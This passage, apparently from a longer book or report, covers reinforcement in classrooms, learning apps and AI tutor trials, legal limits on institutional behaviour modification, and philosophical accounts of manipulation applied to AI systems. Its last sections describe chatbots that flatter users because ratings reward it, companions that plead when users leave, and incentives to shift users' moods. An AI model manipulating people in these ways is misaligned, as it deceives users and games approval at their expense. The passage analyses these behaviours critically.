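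This pattern is good evidence that the tokens were reinforcers for those children, and that their teacher's praise alone was not enough. The improvement did not last once the rewards stopped, which is a common weakness of rewards that addiction clinics also face.

In 1973, Drabman, Spitalnik and O'Leary tried to make good behaviour last. Eight disruptive boys in a remedial reading class earned points according to their teacher's ratings. The boys then began rating themselves, and had to match the teacher's ratings to earn full points. The teacher gradually checked fewer of the boys, until all were awarding their own points unchecked. Disruption stayed low, and it also fell in a part of the lesson that earned no points. The researchers had gradually withdrawn the teacher's supervision, but the boys were still getting points at the end.

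Giving pupils control over rewards can also fail. *Self Control Procedure for the Maintenance of Nondisruptive Behavior* (1978) discusses an earlier study in which letting pupils set their own points proved "ineffective and troublesome". That study had not clearly shown that the points were reinforcers. The procedure had worked in studies that first established this, which suggests that it is better to find a reward that works before giving pupils more control over it.

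### "Be still, be quiet, be docile"

A reward can change a pupil's behaviour without doing the pupil any good. Winett and Winkler made this point in a 1972 review of classroom programmes in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. Most of the programmes rewarded children for staying in their seats, keeping quiet and looking at the teacher or their books. Winett and Winkler summed up the message to children as "be still, be quiet, be docile". They accepted that the rewards changed behaviour, but objected that psychologists had adopted schools' wish for order without asking whether so much order helped children learn.

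O'Leary replied the same year that the review had overlooked programmes that rewarded academic work, but he agreed that researchers should think harder about which behaviours they chose. A defender of the programmes could add that children learn little in a class where nobody can hear the teacher. That would justify some quiet, if attention leads to learning.

Ferritor, Buckholdt, Hamblin and Smith tested that assumption in 1972. When they rewarded pupils for paying attention, the pupils paid more attention but got no more of their maths right. When they rewarded correct answers, the maths improved but attention got worse. Attention and maths both improved only when they rewarded both. Two years later, Ayllon and Roberts gave points for accurate reading to five of the most disruptive boys in a fifth-grade class. The boys' reading improved, and they became less disruptive though nobody rewarded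 them for being quiet.

Winett and Winkler's criticism therefore holds for programmes that rewarded only stillness, but not for token economies in general. The pupils' attention in Ferritor and colleagues' first experiment resembles engagement with a chatbot. Both are easy to observe and useful to the institution that rewards them, and both can increase while the person gains nothing.

### Points, badges and streaks

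Learning apps use tokens such as points, badges and streaks, which count the days in a row someone has used the app. In 2013 Denny reported a randomised trial with more than 1,000 university students who used PeerWise, a website where students write and answer multiple-choice questions. Students who could earn badges contributed more and kept using the site for longer, with no loss of quality. The groups were meant to differ only in the badges, so this trial is better evidence that badges increase use than any trial of a whole app.

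More use doesn't guarantee more learning or enjoyment. A 2015 study by Hanus and Fox compared two versions of a university course, one with badges and a leaderboard. Students in that version became less motivated over the term and did worse in the final exam. But the study compared only two classes, which may have differed in other ways, and the leaderboard, rather than the badges, may have caused the harm by showing weaker students how they ranked.

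Streaks work a little like the vouchers in addiction clinics, since the user has more to lose each day and one lapse wipes out the total. In experiments that Silverman and Barasch published in 2023, people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed them an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. So a streak can discourage people who miss a day. A gentler rule, like the one that let patients in the methamphetamine trial regain their earlier voucher value, might keep more learners studying.

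The effect of a streak also depends on what it counts. A language app that counts any day with one easy exercise rewards attendance, so a learner could keep a year-long streak by repeating the same lesson.

### A tutor that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

An AI tutor can reward effort directly by controlling when it helps. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

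The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that would help in whatever way pupils asked. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with much longer instructions. These required it to ask pupils for their work so far before helping, give as little information as possible at first, and never give the full solution. They also included the correct answer and the mistakes teachers expected.

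| Help during practice | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks about the same as without AI. The safeguards prevented nearly all the harm, but pupils learned no more than they did with a textbook.

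The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot usually gave one. Asking removed the effort of working the problem out, which could negatively reinforce asking, as in the example of the worried man and his email. With GPT Tutor, help depended on showing some work, much as a voucher depends on a clean sample. Over the four sessions, pupils using GPT Tutor increasingly attempted answers or asked for specific help. This pattern is consistent with shaping, but Bastani and colleagues did not test whether the help was a reinforcer.

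This is a much more direct test of a safeguard than any of the clinical trials, because the model and the pupils' task were the same with and without it. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct ones in its instructions, whereas GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. GPT Base's mistakes may therefore have misled pupils, so the researchers checked the exam problems that matched the practice problems it most often got wrong. Its reasoning errors had lowered practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, which makes copying the likelier explanation. A third chatbot that had the correct solutions and was allowed to reveal them would have shown whether copying or mistakes were responsible.

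Pupils misjudged how the tutors affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A company that relied on their ratings would have missed the harm from GPT Base and overestimated the benefit of GPT Tutor. Heavy use isn't always a bad sign, and in this case it would have been a better guide than ratings, since pupils sent more messages to GPT Tutor and spent 13% more time with it.

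The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show how long the loss lasted.

### Why the 2026 trials disagree

Two trials reported in 2026 gave quite different results.

| Place | How students used the tutor | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons led by teachers | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | In daily remedial maths sessions, when they chose to ask | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |

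Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant meant to build understanding instead of handing over answers. Teachers set the goals, gave pupils starting questions and led a discussion afterwards. The plausible range for the gain is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be anything from trivial to very large. Google makes the product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

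Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google estimated that the benefit for a pupil one standard deviation below average was only about 0.06, close to the Tennessee result. The Tennessee trial took place in remedial sessions, so the pupils' starting level may explain part of the difference between the two studies' overall results.

Ghahramani (2026) writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that questions seeking solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, while questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% to 90%. The change resembles the one in Turkey and could mean that pupils learned which questions got useful replies. But teachers were also gaining experience, and no class used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The technical report says that only 5% of conversations over the whole trial focused on getting direct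 answers, so the two figures must measure different things.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the exercise website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. It too was set up to coach without giving answers. Almost every pupil tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI.

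In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the website's founder, stresses a larger figure, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That figure covers the whole programme, including its ordinary exercises, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot helped. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that keen pupils could use the tutor well, but that "most students don't use it that way".

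The Tennessee results therefore show a weakness in the safeguard that worked in Turkey. Withholding answers protects only pupils who would otherwise copy them, and it teaches nothing to pupils who ignore the tutor. The Turkish pupils had a reason to ask for hints because they had an exam within the hour. Khanmigo isn't the only tutor with low use. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which pupils were supposed to do an hour a week but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another.

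Supervision may explain much of the contrast with Sierra Leone, where the tutor was part of the lesson and pupils didn't have to decide to open it. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and attributed large improvements to closer support for staff and pupils. Google's high participation figures are weak evidence that pupils enjoyed the software, because they used it in class, in lessons their teachers had planned around it.

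Khanmigo, unlike Guided Learning, uses OpenAI's technology (LA School Report), but the choice of AI model probably matters less than one might expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between platforms or between model versions.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Some had an AI tutor, some could move on only after showing mastery, and some had both. Pupils with the tutor attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share correctly. According to FutureEd, an education policy centre, pupils with both the tutor and the mastery rule spent the longest on each question and recovered better after a mistake. The rule gave them a reason to understand their errors, although pupils can sometimes get the required three correct answers in a row by guessing.

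In the other experiment, at ten high schools in Taipei, all the pupils had the same AI tutor. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* explains that one group got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm adjusted the difficulty to each pupil's performance in the other. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam. Choosing the next step to suit the learner is also central to shaping, and here it helped without making the tutor warmer or the lessons longer.

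Most of these programmes were short or new to the pupils, and their enthusiasm may not last. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* (Potel and Kumashiro, 2026) describes a study of language learners whose interest in a chatbot dropped quickly after they used it, compared with their interest in a human partner. Pupils who stop using a tutor won't become dependent on it, but they won't learn much from it either. If they keep using it, the test that matters is one they take without it, as the Turkish pupils did with their laptops closed. Researchers don't yet know whether pupils would do better on such a test if the tutor gave fewer hints as the term went on, just as the teacher checked Drabman's eight boys less often over time.

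## Consent rules, review boards and courts in behaviour modification

Most people in the early institutional reward programmes lived in psychiatric hospitals and prisons and could not leave. The staff who handed out rewards also controlled their food, beds and movements. Pupils using an AI tutor can ignore it, and addiction patients can drop out of a voucher programme. In the 1970s, lawyers, judges and psychologists worked out rules for the institutional programmes, and professional codes still contain many of them.

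### Paying tokens for privacy

Ayllon and Azrin set up a pioneering token economy in the early 1960s on a ward for chronically psychotic patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. As Wexler (1974) explains in *Of Rights and Reinforcers*, they chose rewards by watching what patients already did often. Some patients hid belongings under their mattresses, so the staff charged tokens for the key to a locked cabinet. Others hid around the ward for privacy, so the staff also charged tokens for a portable screen or a bedroom with a door. Patients earned the tokens by looking after themselves and doing hospital chores.

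The patients did much more work, but eight of the 44 did not respond at all. Those eight did little except eat and sleep, so Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control food and beds as well. Several later programmes did so. At Patton State Hospital, new patients paid one token for a meal and one for permission to go to bed. Some told the nurses that the state had a duty to feed them and that keeping them out of the dining room was illegal.

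Wexler, a law professor, pointed out that rewards such as privacy depend on deprivation, because a hospital can offer privacy as a reward only to patients who don't already have it. Vouchers for drug-free urine samples are different, because a patient who earns none still keeps everything they had before. Critics also objected to having patients earn rewards by doing chores, which saved the hospital money whether or not they helped the patients.

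### The rights that Alabama patients won

In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama set minimum standards for two state psychiatric hospitals. The case was mainly about neglect, including overcrowding, fire hazards and unpaid work. But the standards also gave patients a right to most of Anna's rewards. Every patient was to have a comfortable bed, a locker, a chair, an adequate diet, and a screen or curtain for privacy. The hospitals could no longer require patients to do maintenance work, or make privileges or release depend on it. Patients who volunteered for such work had to get the minimum wage.

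The court also required informed consent for aversive conditioning, which uses unpleasant consequences to discourage a behaviour. A human rights committee at each hospital had to review every rehabilitation programme and research proposal. A professional not in charge of the patient's care had to review the treatment plan at least every 90 days.

Many behaviour therapists feared that apathetic patients would have no reason to improve. Wexler describes a case that supports this fear. A severely depressed and obese woman in a Nevada hospital dreaded undressing in front of the five others in her dormitory. She and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens for a private room by losing weight. She lost the weight, her depression lifted and she left the hospital. Under the Alabama standards she would have had a curtain anyway, so she might have had less reason to diet. But this was one patient,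 with no comparison, and she had helped to choose the goal.

Another therapist, who had previously made patients earn their meals, complied with the letter of the new rules by blending all the courses together and serving the mush free. Patients who wanted their food in separate portions still had to pay tokens.

Wexler thought therapists could find rewards that didn't involve taking away necessities. Some long-term patients would work for the chance to feed kittens, or to have their eggs soft-boiled instead of hard-boiled. A programme run by George Fairweather used only money and passes as rewards, provided food and beds free, and seemed at least as good at returning patients to the community as traditional token economies were.

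Carrying out the standards was harder than ordering them. According to Disability Justice's *Wyatt v. Stickney*, the litigation lasted more than three decades and cost an estimated $15 million or more. The court also ordered more staff and better buildings, so even a clear improvement in patients' health would not show that the consent rules or committees had caused it.

### A prison programme called START

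In September 1972 the US Bureau of Prisons opened a unit in Springfield, Missouri, for men whom other federal prisons had kept in long-term segregation. The programme, called START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training), aimed to prepare them for ordinary prison life rather than for life outside.

*Behavior Modification Programs*, an audit by the US General Accounting Office, describes how the prison programme worked. New arrivals had little time out of their cells and few possessions. Staff rated each man every day on 12 kinds of behaviour, from hygiene to work, and enough "good days" moved him up a level. Higher levels brought more showers, longer recreation and a larger allowance at the prison shop. A man who never had a bad day would need 195 good days after his first week. One who refused to take part stayed on the lowest level, with two hours of recreation a week, and could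 expect a transfer only after a year.

Nobody asked the prisoners whether they wanted to join the programme, and several sued. The government argued that it had to remove privileges so that the men could earn them back, and that their complaints proved the privileges were effective rewards. Wexler called this a Catch-22 because, under this reasoning, prisoners could keep only the rights they didn't mind losing.

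The Bureau announced in February 1974 that it would close START, citing cost and a shortage of suitable prisoners. In *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri nevertheless ruled that prisoners were entitled to a hearing before such a transfer, because it brought a major change in the conditions of confinement, even if the programme was called "treatment". The court did not decide whether prisoners could withdraw freely or whether START was cruel, since the programme no longer existed. Of the court's three expert advisers, one was broadly favourable, one was unfavourable, and the third liked the general design but thought that such programmes should be voluntary.

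The Bureau counted ten of the 23 men who entered START as having completed it. Four of those ten were back in long-term segregation by August 1974. START had no control group and no planned follow-up, which GAO criticised, so nobody could say whether it had done better than ordinary segregation. Some men had to stay after meeting every requirement because other prisons refused to take them, which broke the programme's central promise.

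The Bureau adopted this safeguard in October 1974, when it revised its disciplinary rules to meet the Supreme Court's standards for hearings. But GAO also examined a similar unit in Marion, Illinois. Officials had dropped its name, CARE, because such acronyms attracted bad publicity. The renamed programme was supposed to reward progress towards clear goals, but it set hardly any, and some prisoners told the auditors they didn't know what they had to do to get out.

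An Illinois case ended similarly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Armstrong v. Bensinger*, an appeals court required notice and a fair hearing for prisoners sent to a behaviour modification unit, and officials soon turned the unit into an ordinary segregation unit. Ending a reward programme can remove one kind of pressure without improving the conditions that made its rewards valuable.

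### From court orders to professional rules

A US Senate subcommittee published a much wider inquiry in 1974. According to the summary by NCJRS (1974), a US government criminal justice library, federal agencies were heavily involved in behaviour modification, and a number of them funded or approved research without effective review or standards for taking part. The inquiry did not estimate how many people the programmes had harmed.

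Psychologists disagreed about whether behaviour modification needed rules of its own. In 1975 Friedman, a lawyer on the American Psychological Association's commission on the subject, proposed detailed standards in *Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Mental Institutions and Prisons*. He argued that they would protect patients and give conscientious therapists some security. He also questioned whether consent inside an institution could be truly voluntary. A prisoner who hopes for early release, for example, may not feel free to refuse.

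The commission's final report, *Ethical issues in behavior modification* (Stolz, 1978), recommended against special guidelines for behavioural methods. It held that these methods were no more open to abuse than other psychological treatments and that the same ethical standards should apply to all of them. This position was consistent, since a talk therapist can also pursue goals the client never chose. But it did not solve the problem of staff who control a person's food and freedom.

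Israel Goldiamond's 1974 paper *Toward a Constructional Approach to Social Problems* had proposed a different starting point, treatment as a contract in which client and therapist agree on the goal, the methods and what each will do. The therapist asks what the client wants to achieve, what they can already do, which steps would get them there and what would keep them going. The aim is to build new behaviour rather than merely suppress a problem. A therapist might teach the man who keeps asking a chatbot about his email to raise difficulties with his manager, rather than just forbid the questions. But a contract offers little protection to someone who can't realistically refuse it.

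Montrose Wolf argued in 1978 that researchers should also ask clients and others affected whether the goals matter, whether the methods are acceptable and whether they are happy with the results. He called this "social validity". The proposal was striking because the field distrusted self-reports, but researchers had reason to ask, since a count of completed tasks can't show whether the tasks were worth doing. Satisfaction can't replace the count either, because people can misjudge their own results. The Turkish pupils who used GPT Base, for example, didn't realise that they had learned less.

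The current form of the Behavior Analyst Certification Board's code took effect in 2022. The table compares the code's main duties with the Alabama standards.

| Safeguard | Alabama court, 1972 | Certification board's code, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | Required for aversive conditioning and other hazardous treatment | Required for services in general, with a right to withdraw |
| Assent | No general rule | Sought where applicable from clients who cannot legally consent |
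| Choice of goals | Professionals write the treatment plan | Clients and others affected take part |
| Least restrictive method | A right to the least restrictive conditions needed | Restrictive methods only if milder ones have failed or delay is riskier |
| Independent review | Human rights committee and 90-day review | Compliance with any required review |
| Measurement | Weekly progress notes | Continuing data collection, with changes if treatment isn't working |
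| Planned end | Timetable, discharge criteria and aftercare plan | Criteria for stopping and a plan for moving on |

The Alabama court protected patients from deprivation and dangerous treatment but left professionals to choose the goals. The biggest change in the newer code is that practitioners should involve the client, including one who can't sign a consent form.

### Approval at the Judge Rotenberg Center

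The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts is a hard test of whether formal approval is an adequate safeguard. It uses a device that gives some disabled residents electric shocks through the skin to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. The shocks are punishments rather than rewards, but the case is relevant because the center has had much of the oversight that reformers wanted. A Massachusetts judge must authorise each resident's shock treatment after considering what the resident would choose if competent to decide.

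That oversight did not stop staff from shocking two residents in 2007, when a hoax caller posing as a supervisor told them to. They gave one resident 77 shocks and the other 29. A judge who approves a plan in advance can't check each use of the device.

*FDA seeks ban on electric stimulation devices*, from the regulatory affairs association RAPS, reports that in 2012 a court saw graphic video of one resident's treatment, in a case brought by the resident's mother. The next year, a United Nations report accused the center of violating the convention against torture. The center's officials say they use shocks only with clients who have exhausted other options.

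The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the devices for this purpose in 2020. MedTech Dive reported that the agency found weak evidence that they work and strong evidence for alternatives. The agency has also said that many people who receive the shocks have difficulty speaking out about their treatment, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

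An appeals court overturned the ban by two votes to one in July 2021. The judges found that the FDA had exceeded its authority (Disability Scoop, *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices*, 2021), so the ruling doesn't vindicate the treatment. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 2022, and the FDA proposed a new ban in 2024. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a final rule was due that May. The FDA had not published it by 1 June, so federal law still allowed the center to use the devices.

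### What researchers record

Published research doesn't fully show whether practitioners carry out their professional duties. In 2021, Morris, Detrick and Peterson reviewed behavioural research involving people with autism and other developmental disabilities, and found that few studies described obtaining participants' assent. Some researchers may have sought assent without reporting it, but when a study doesn't mention it, readers can't tell whether a child who pushed the materials away got a break or another instruction.

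Records of harm are also sparse. Bottema-Beutel, Crowley, Sandbank and Woynaroski (2021) examined 150 reports of trials of behavioural and other non-drug therapies for young autistic children. Only 11 mentioned adverse events. The other 139 don't show whether anyone was harmed. Researchers who measure only new words or completed tasks could count a frightened child as a success.

Wolf's proposal fared little better in its first two decades. In 1999 Carr and colleagues found that under 13% of articles in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, where Wolf had published his argument, reported whether people found the treatment or its results acceptable.

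Financial interests make the gaps more worrying. In another 2021 study, Bottema-Beutel and Crowley found that 84% of recent behavioural studies of autism had at least one author who worked as a provider of such therapy or training. Only 2% disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Providers may know a therapy best, but they also have a reason not to look hard for its harms.

### The dispute over autism therapy

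Many autistic critics object to the goals of behavioural therapy as well as its methods. Ari Ne'eman, a founder of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, has argued that measures of success shouldn't reward "passing" as non-autistic. A child who stops flapping their hands or learns to make eye contact may look better to adults while feeling worse. Critics also fear that years of being rewarded for obedience teach children not to refuse, which could put them at risk of abuse. Winett and Winkler's objection to making pupils quiet and docile was similar, but the autistic critics include people who went through the therapy themselves.

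Some people who received behavioural therapy report lasting trauma. In a 2018 online survey by Kupferstein, 46% of respondents who had received it met the study's threshold for post-traumatic stress. Justin Leaf and other behaviour analysts replied that the survey used leading questions and an unsound measure of trauma. The survey also relied on volunteers, so it can't show how common trauma is or that the therapy caused it. But practitioners can't rule out trauma by citing trials that didn't check for harm.

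Practitioners also say that critics often describe methods the field has abandoned, and that good therapy teaches children to communicate, use the toilet or stop hitting their own heads. These goals are much easier to defend than eye contact. In 2022 the Association for Behavior Analysis International, the field's main scientific society, took a position against electric skin shock. Practice has clearly changed in some places, but we can't tell from a policy change what happens in an ordinary session.

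Researchers can test whether a child agrees to a treatment even if the child doesn't speak. Hanley, Piazza, Fisher and Maglieri did so in 2005 with two children who had severe behaviour problems. Each child learned which switch led to which treatment, then chose repeatedly between the switches. Both preferred a treatment that included a mild punishment to one that used only rewards. A study of two children can't settle the ethics of punishment, but it shows that adults may guess wrongly about what a child would accept.

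In 1974 Wexler wondered whether rewards would lose their force if patients could withdraw from a programme at any time and have the same things free. In a more recent experiment that bears on this question, Rajaraman, Hanley and colleagues (2022) treated five children with dangerous behaviour and let them choose throughout whether to practise new skills for rewards, "hang out" with favourite toys and activities without earning them, or leave the room. The children overwhelmingly chose to practise. Their dangerous behaviour stopped during treatment, and they learned to cope with long periods of activities they disliked. The rewards therefore worked for these five children even though they were free to leave. The study had no comparison group without that freedom, so it can't show that the freedom improved the results.

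## Where shaping behaviour becomes manipulation

Rules about consent assume that some ways of influencing people are acceptable and others aren't. The psychologists Carl Rogers and B. F. Skinner had already argued about whether anyone can separate the two. They debated the control of human behaviour on 4 September 1956 at the American Psychological Association's annual meeting in Chicago, and *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*.

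### Rogers and Skinner on control

According to Dooley, in *Kuhn and Psychology*, neither man doubted that psychologists could control people's behaviour. They disagreed about whether psychologists should.

Skinner argued that everybody controls other people and is controlled by them. Most of us condemn coercion and compulsion but accept inducement and persuasion. Skinner thought all four were methods of control that differed only in how well they worked and how easily people noticed them. In his view, the weak or inconspicuous methods seem harmless because they leave people with the illusion that they chose for themselves. He still thought some kinds of control were unacceptable, and he expected despotic rule and relationships like slavery to be among the first practices to disappear once psychologists studied behaviour properly. But he wanted people to judge which kinds were acceptable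 by experiment rather than by inherited ideas about freedom.

Rogers had two replies. The first used Skinner's own example of a bridge. Engineers can work out how to build a bridge, but somebody has to decide first that there should be one. Similarly, an experiment can compare two methods of controlling people without showing that controlling them is a good idea. The second reply, drawn from therapy, was that clients became submissive and rigid when therapists controlled them, and more open and creative when therapists refused to. Rogers accepted that, scientifically, behaviour has prior causes, but he held that the experience of making a responsible choice is just as much a fact.

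Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other people and circumstances in the client's life, not to the client. Dooley thinks the two men talked past each other because each judged the other's evidence by standards the other rejected.

Skinner had the better case on the facts. Truax later found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11* quotes Skinner's later conclusion that nobody can help a person without exerting control.

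A listener can't avoid reinforcing something, but we can still draw a line, because the listener can be to blame for what they choose to reinforce and how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) imagines a man called Jones on his way to a job interview, in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and the unavoidable bumping doesn't excuse the shove. Rogers's point about the bridge also stands, because a school can't learn whether quiet was worth having by counting quiet children.

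Skinner noticed that people question a psychotherapist's right to control behaviour less often than a government's or a business's. One reason he gave, quoted in *Recent Issues. Chapter 7*, was that therapists had "not demonstrated any threatening power". The measured effects of chatbots on individual users are also mostly modest, but one company's chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

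### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to say which kinds of influence between the two should count as manipulation.

One idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion works by giving people reasons, so it makes sense to look for manipulation where reasons play no part. If a subliminal message could make people buy a drink, nearly everyone would call it manipulation. The philosopher Eric Cave also counts "crude behavioral conditioning" as manipulation of this kind, which would seem to include a good deal of reinforcement. But reinforcement doesn't always bypass reasoning. Although Rosenfeld and Baer's two participants changed their wording without noticing, many people in the "mm-hmm" experiments had worked out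 what prompted the murmur.

The bypassing account also has trouble with everyday cases. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it, so a strict version of the account doesn't count guilt trips as manipulation. A looser version that counts any appeal to feeling would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for an interview. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons and deliberately get them to use it badly. This covers guilt trips but doesn't settle which reasons matter, such as those the person already recognises or those a better-informed person would have.

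Another view is that manipulation is trickery. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago makes Othello jealous without cause. A manipulator can also trick someone without giving them a false belief, by making them feel too much guilt or dwell on a detail that hardly matters. Philosophers who take this view disagree about whether the manipulator has to know that the belief or feeling is unjustified. The main counterexample is a teenager who nags for a new phone. The teenager seems to manipulate their parents without tricking them, since the parents know exactly what the teenager wants and give in because they are tired.

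Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but the doctor hasn't persuaded the patient that the drug is a good idea. Pressure can't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, though, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that *some* manipulation works this way.

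Joel Rudinow combined the two approaches in 1978 by defining manipulation as either deceiving people or playing on their weaknesses. This covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Robert Noggle has since suggested that both kinds of manipulation cause mistakes. Iago causes a mistaken feeling, while the nagging teenager gets the parents to act against their better judgement.

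Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation targets weaknesses in how people make decisions. This view is appealing because people can't resist an influence they don't know about. Guilt trips are again a problem for it, because the target usually sees what is happening. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, conclude that hiddenness is a good rough indicator of manipulation but shouldn't be the whole test. One reply is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager who wants a phone hides neither the nagging nor the reason for it.

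Susser and colleagues also say that manipulation undermines people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply, argues that people can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. That seems right, since a chatbot could manipulate someone into staying for two more minutes without making them any less able to decide where to live.

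In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that manipulation is sometimes open, and looks instead at why the influencer chose a method. On this view, manipulators choose a method because it works, and are indifferent to whether it shows the other person good reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he stopped calling this attitude "carelessness" because the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. One of his examples is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, since whether the story is true doesn't affect their choice to share it.

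Indifference describes training on approval well, because a count of thumbs-up clicks doesn't record whether the replies gave anyone a good reason. But defining manipulation as indifference may include too much. A friend who tells a joke to calm someone before an exam also chooses the joke because it works. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks no strict definition of manipulation is possible, accepts that many such kindnesses count as manipulation and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. If the word is meant as a criticism, its definition needs to include more than indifference.

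### Applying the idea to AI systems

Philosophers developed most of these accounts with people in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation by an AI system into four elements that researchers might be able to measure: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an **incentive** to change people if doing so would raise its score in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. For the man with the blunt email, one arrow runs from the chatbot's reply to his relief, and another from his relief to the thumbs-up. The system can therefore raise its score by changing how he feels. It may never learn to do so, and the diagram may be wrong.

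Manipulation might also come from the training data, so looking only at the training signal could miss it. Language models learn from novels and internet posts in which people manipulate each other, and might imitate this even when it earns no reward. Yang and colleagues found that sycophantic advice became more common while models were imitating example answers, which is a reason to check the training data as well as the ratings.

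A system has **intent**, in the limited sense used here, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Carroll and colleagues use this definition to separate a consistent pattern from an accident, such as a system trying a manipulative reply once while exploring at random. They aren't claiming that the system has a mind.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and genuinely agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. A guilt trip doesn't clearly fit either category, because people may recognise and resent it but still give in, even though they are free to refuse.

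An influence causes **harm** if the person would have been better off without it. People change anyway, so to measure harm, researchers have to estimate what the person would have been like without the influence. Change alone isn't harm, since software that teaches maths is supposed to change what pupils believe.

Developers might be able to remove some of these incentives by training a system as if its replies couldn't affect certain things about the user, such as their mood. The system would then gain nothing by trying to change those things. Someone would still have to decide which things to protect, because it would make little sense to stop a therapy chatbot from trying to improve users' moods.

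### Five cases compared

The table applies the philosophers' accounts to five kinds of shaping. The judgements depend on details that differ between products.

| Case | Bypasses or damages reasoning? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Hidden? | Indifferent to good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher for a clean drug test | No | No | Perhaps, if the patient badly needs the money | No | Probably not, as the clinic openly offers a reason |
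| Tutor's praise for effort | Not if it is accurate | Only if it exaggerates | Very little | Partly, as pupils may not see its purpose | Not if it tells pupils what they did well |
| Study streak | Sometimes | Only if the count passes for progress | Yes | No | Yes, if the company chose it to increase visits |
| Companion that pleads when the user leaves | Yes | Yes, if it fakes distress | Yes | No | Yes |
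| Flattery that arose from ratings | Yes | Yes, unless trickery requires intent | No | Yes, unless hiding requires intent | Yes |

Paying people with vouchers for a urine sample may look like crude conditioning, but it doesn't seem very manipulative, because the patient knows what earns the money, how much it is and when it will end. Poor patients may find the last and largest voucher hard to turn down. Still, a patient who refuses it loses nothing they already had, unlike a patient whose refusal would upset their doctor.

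Whether a tutor's praise is manipulative depends almost entirely on whether it is true. Telling pupils they worked hard when they copied the answer gives them a false picture of themselves and reinforces copying.

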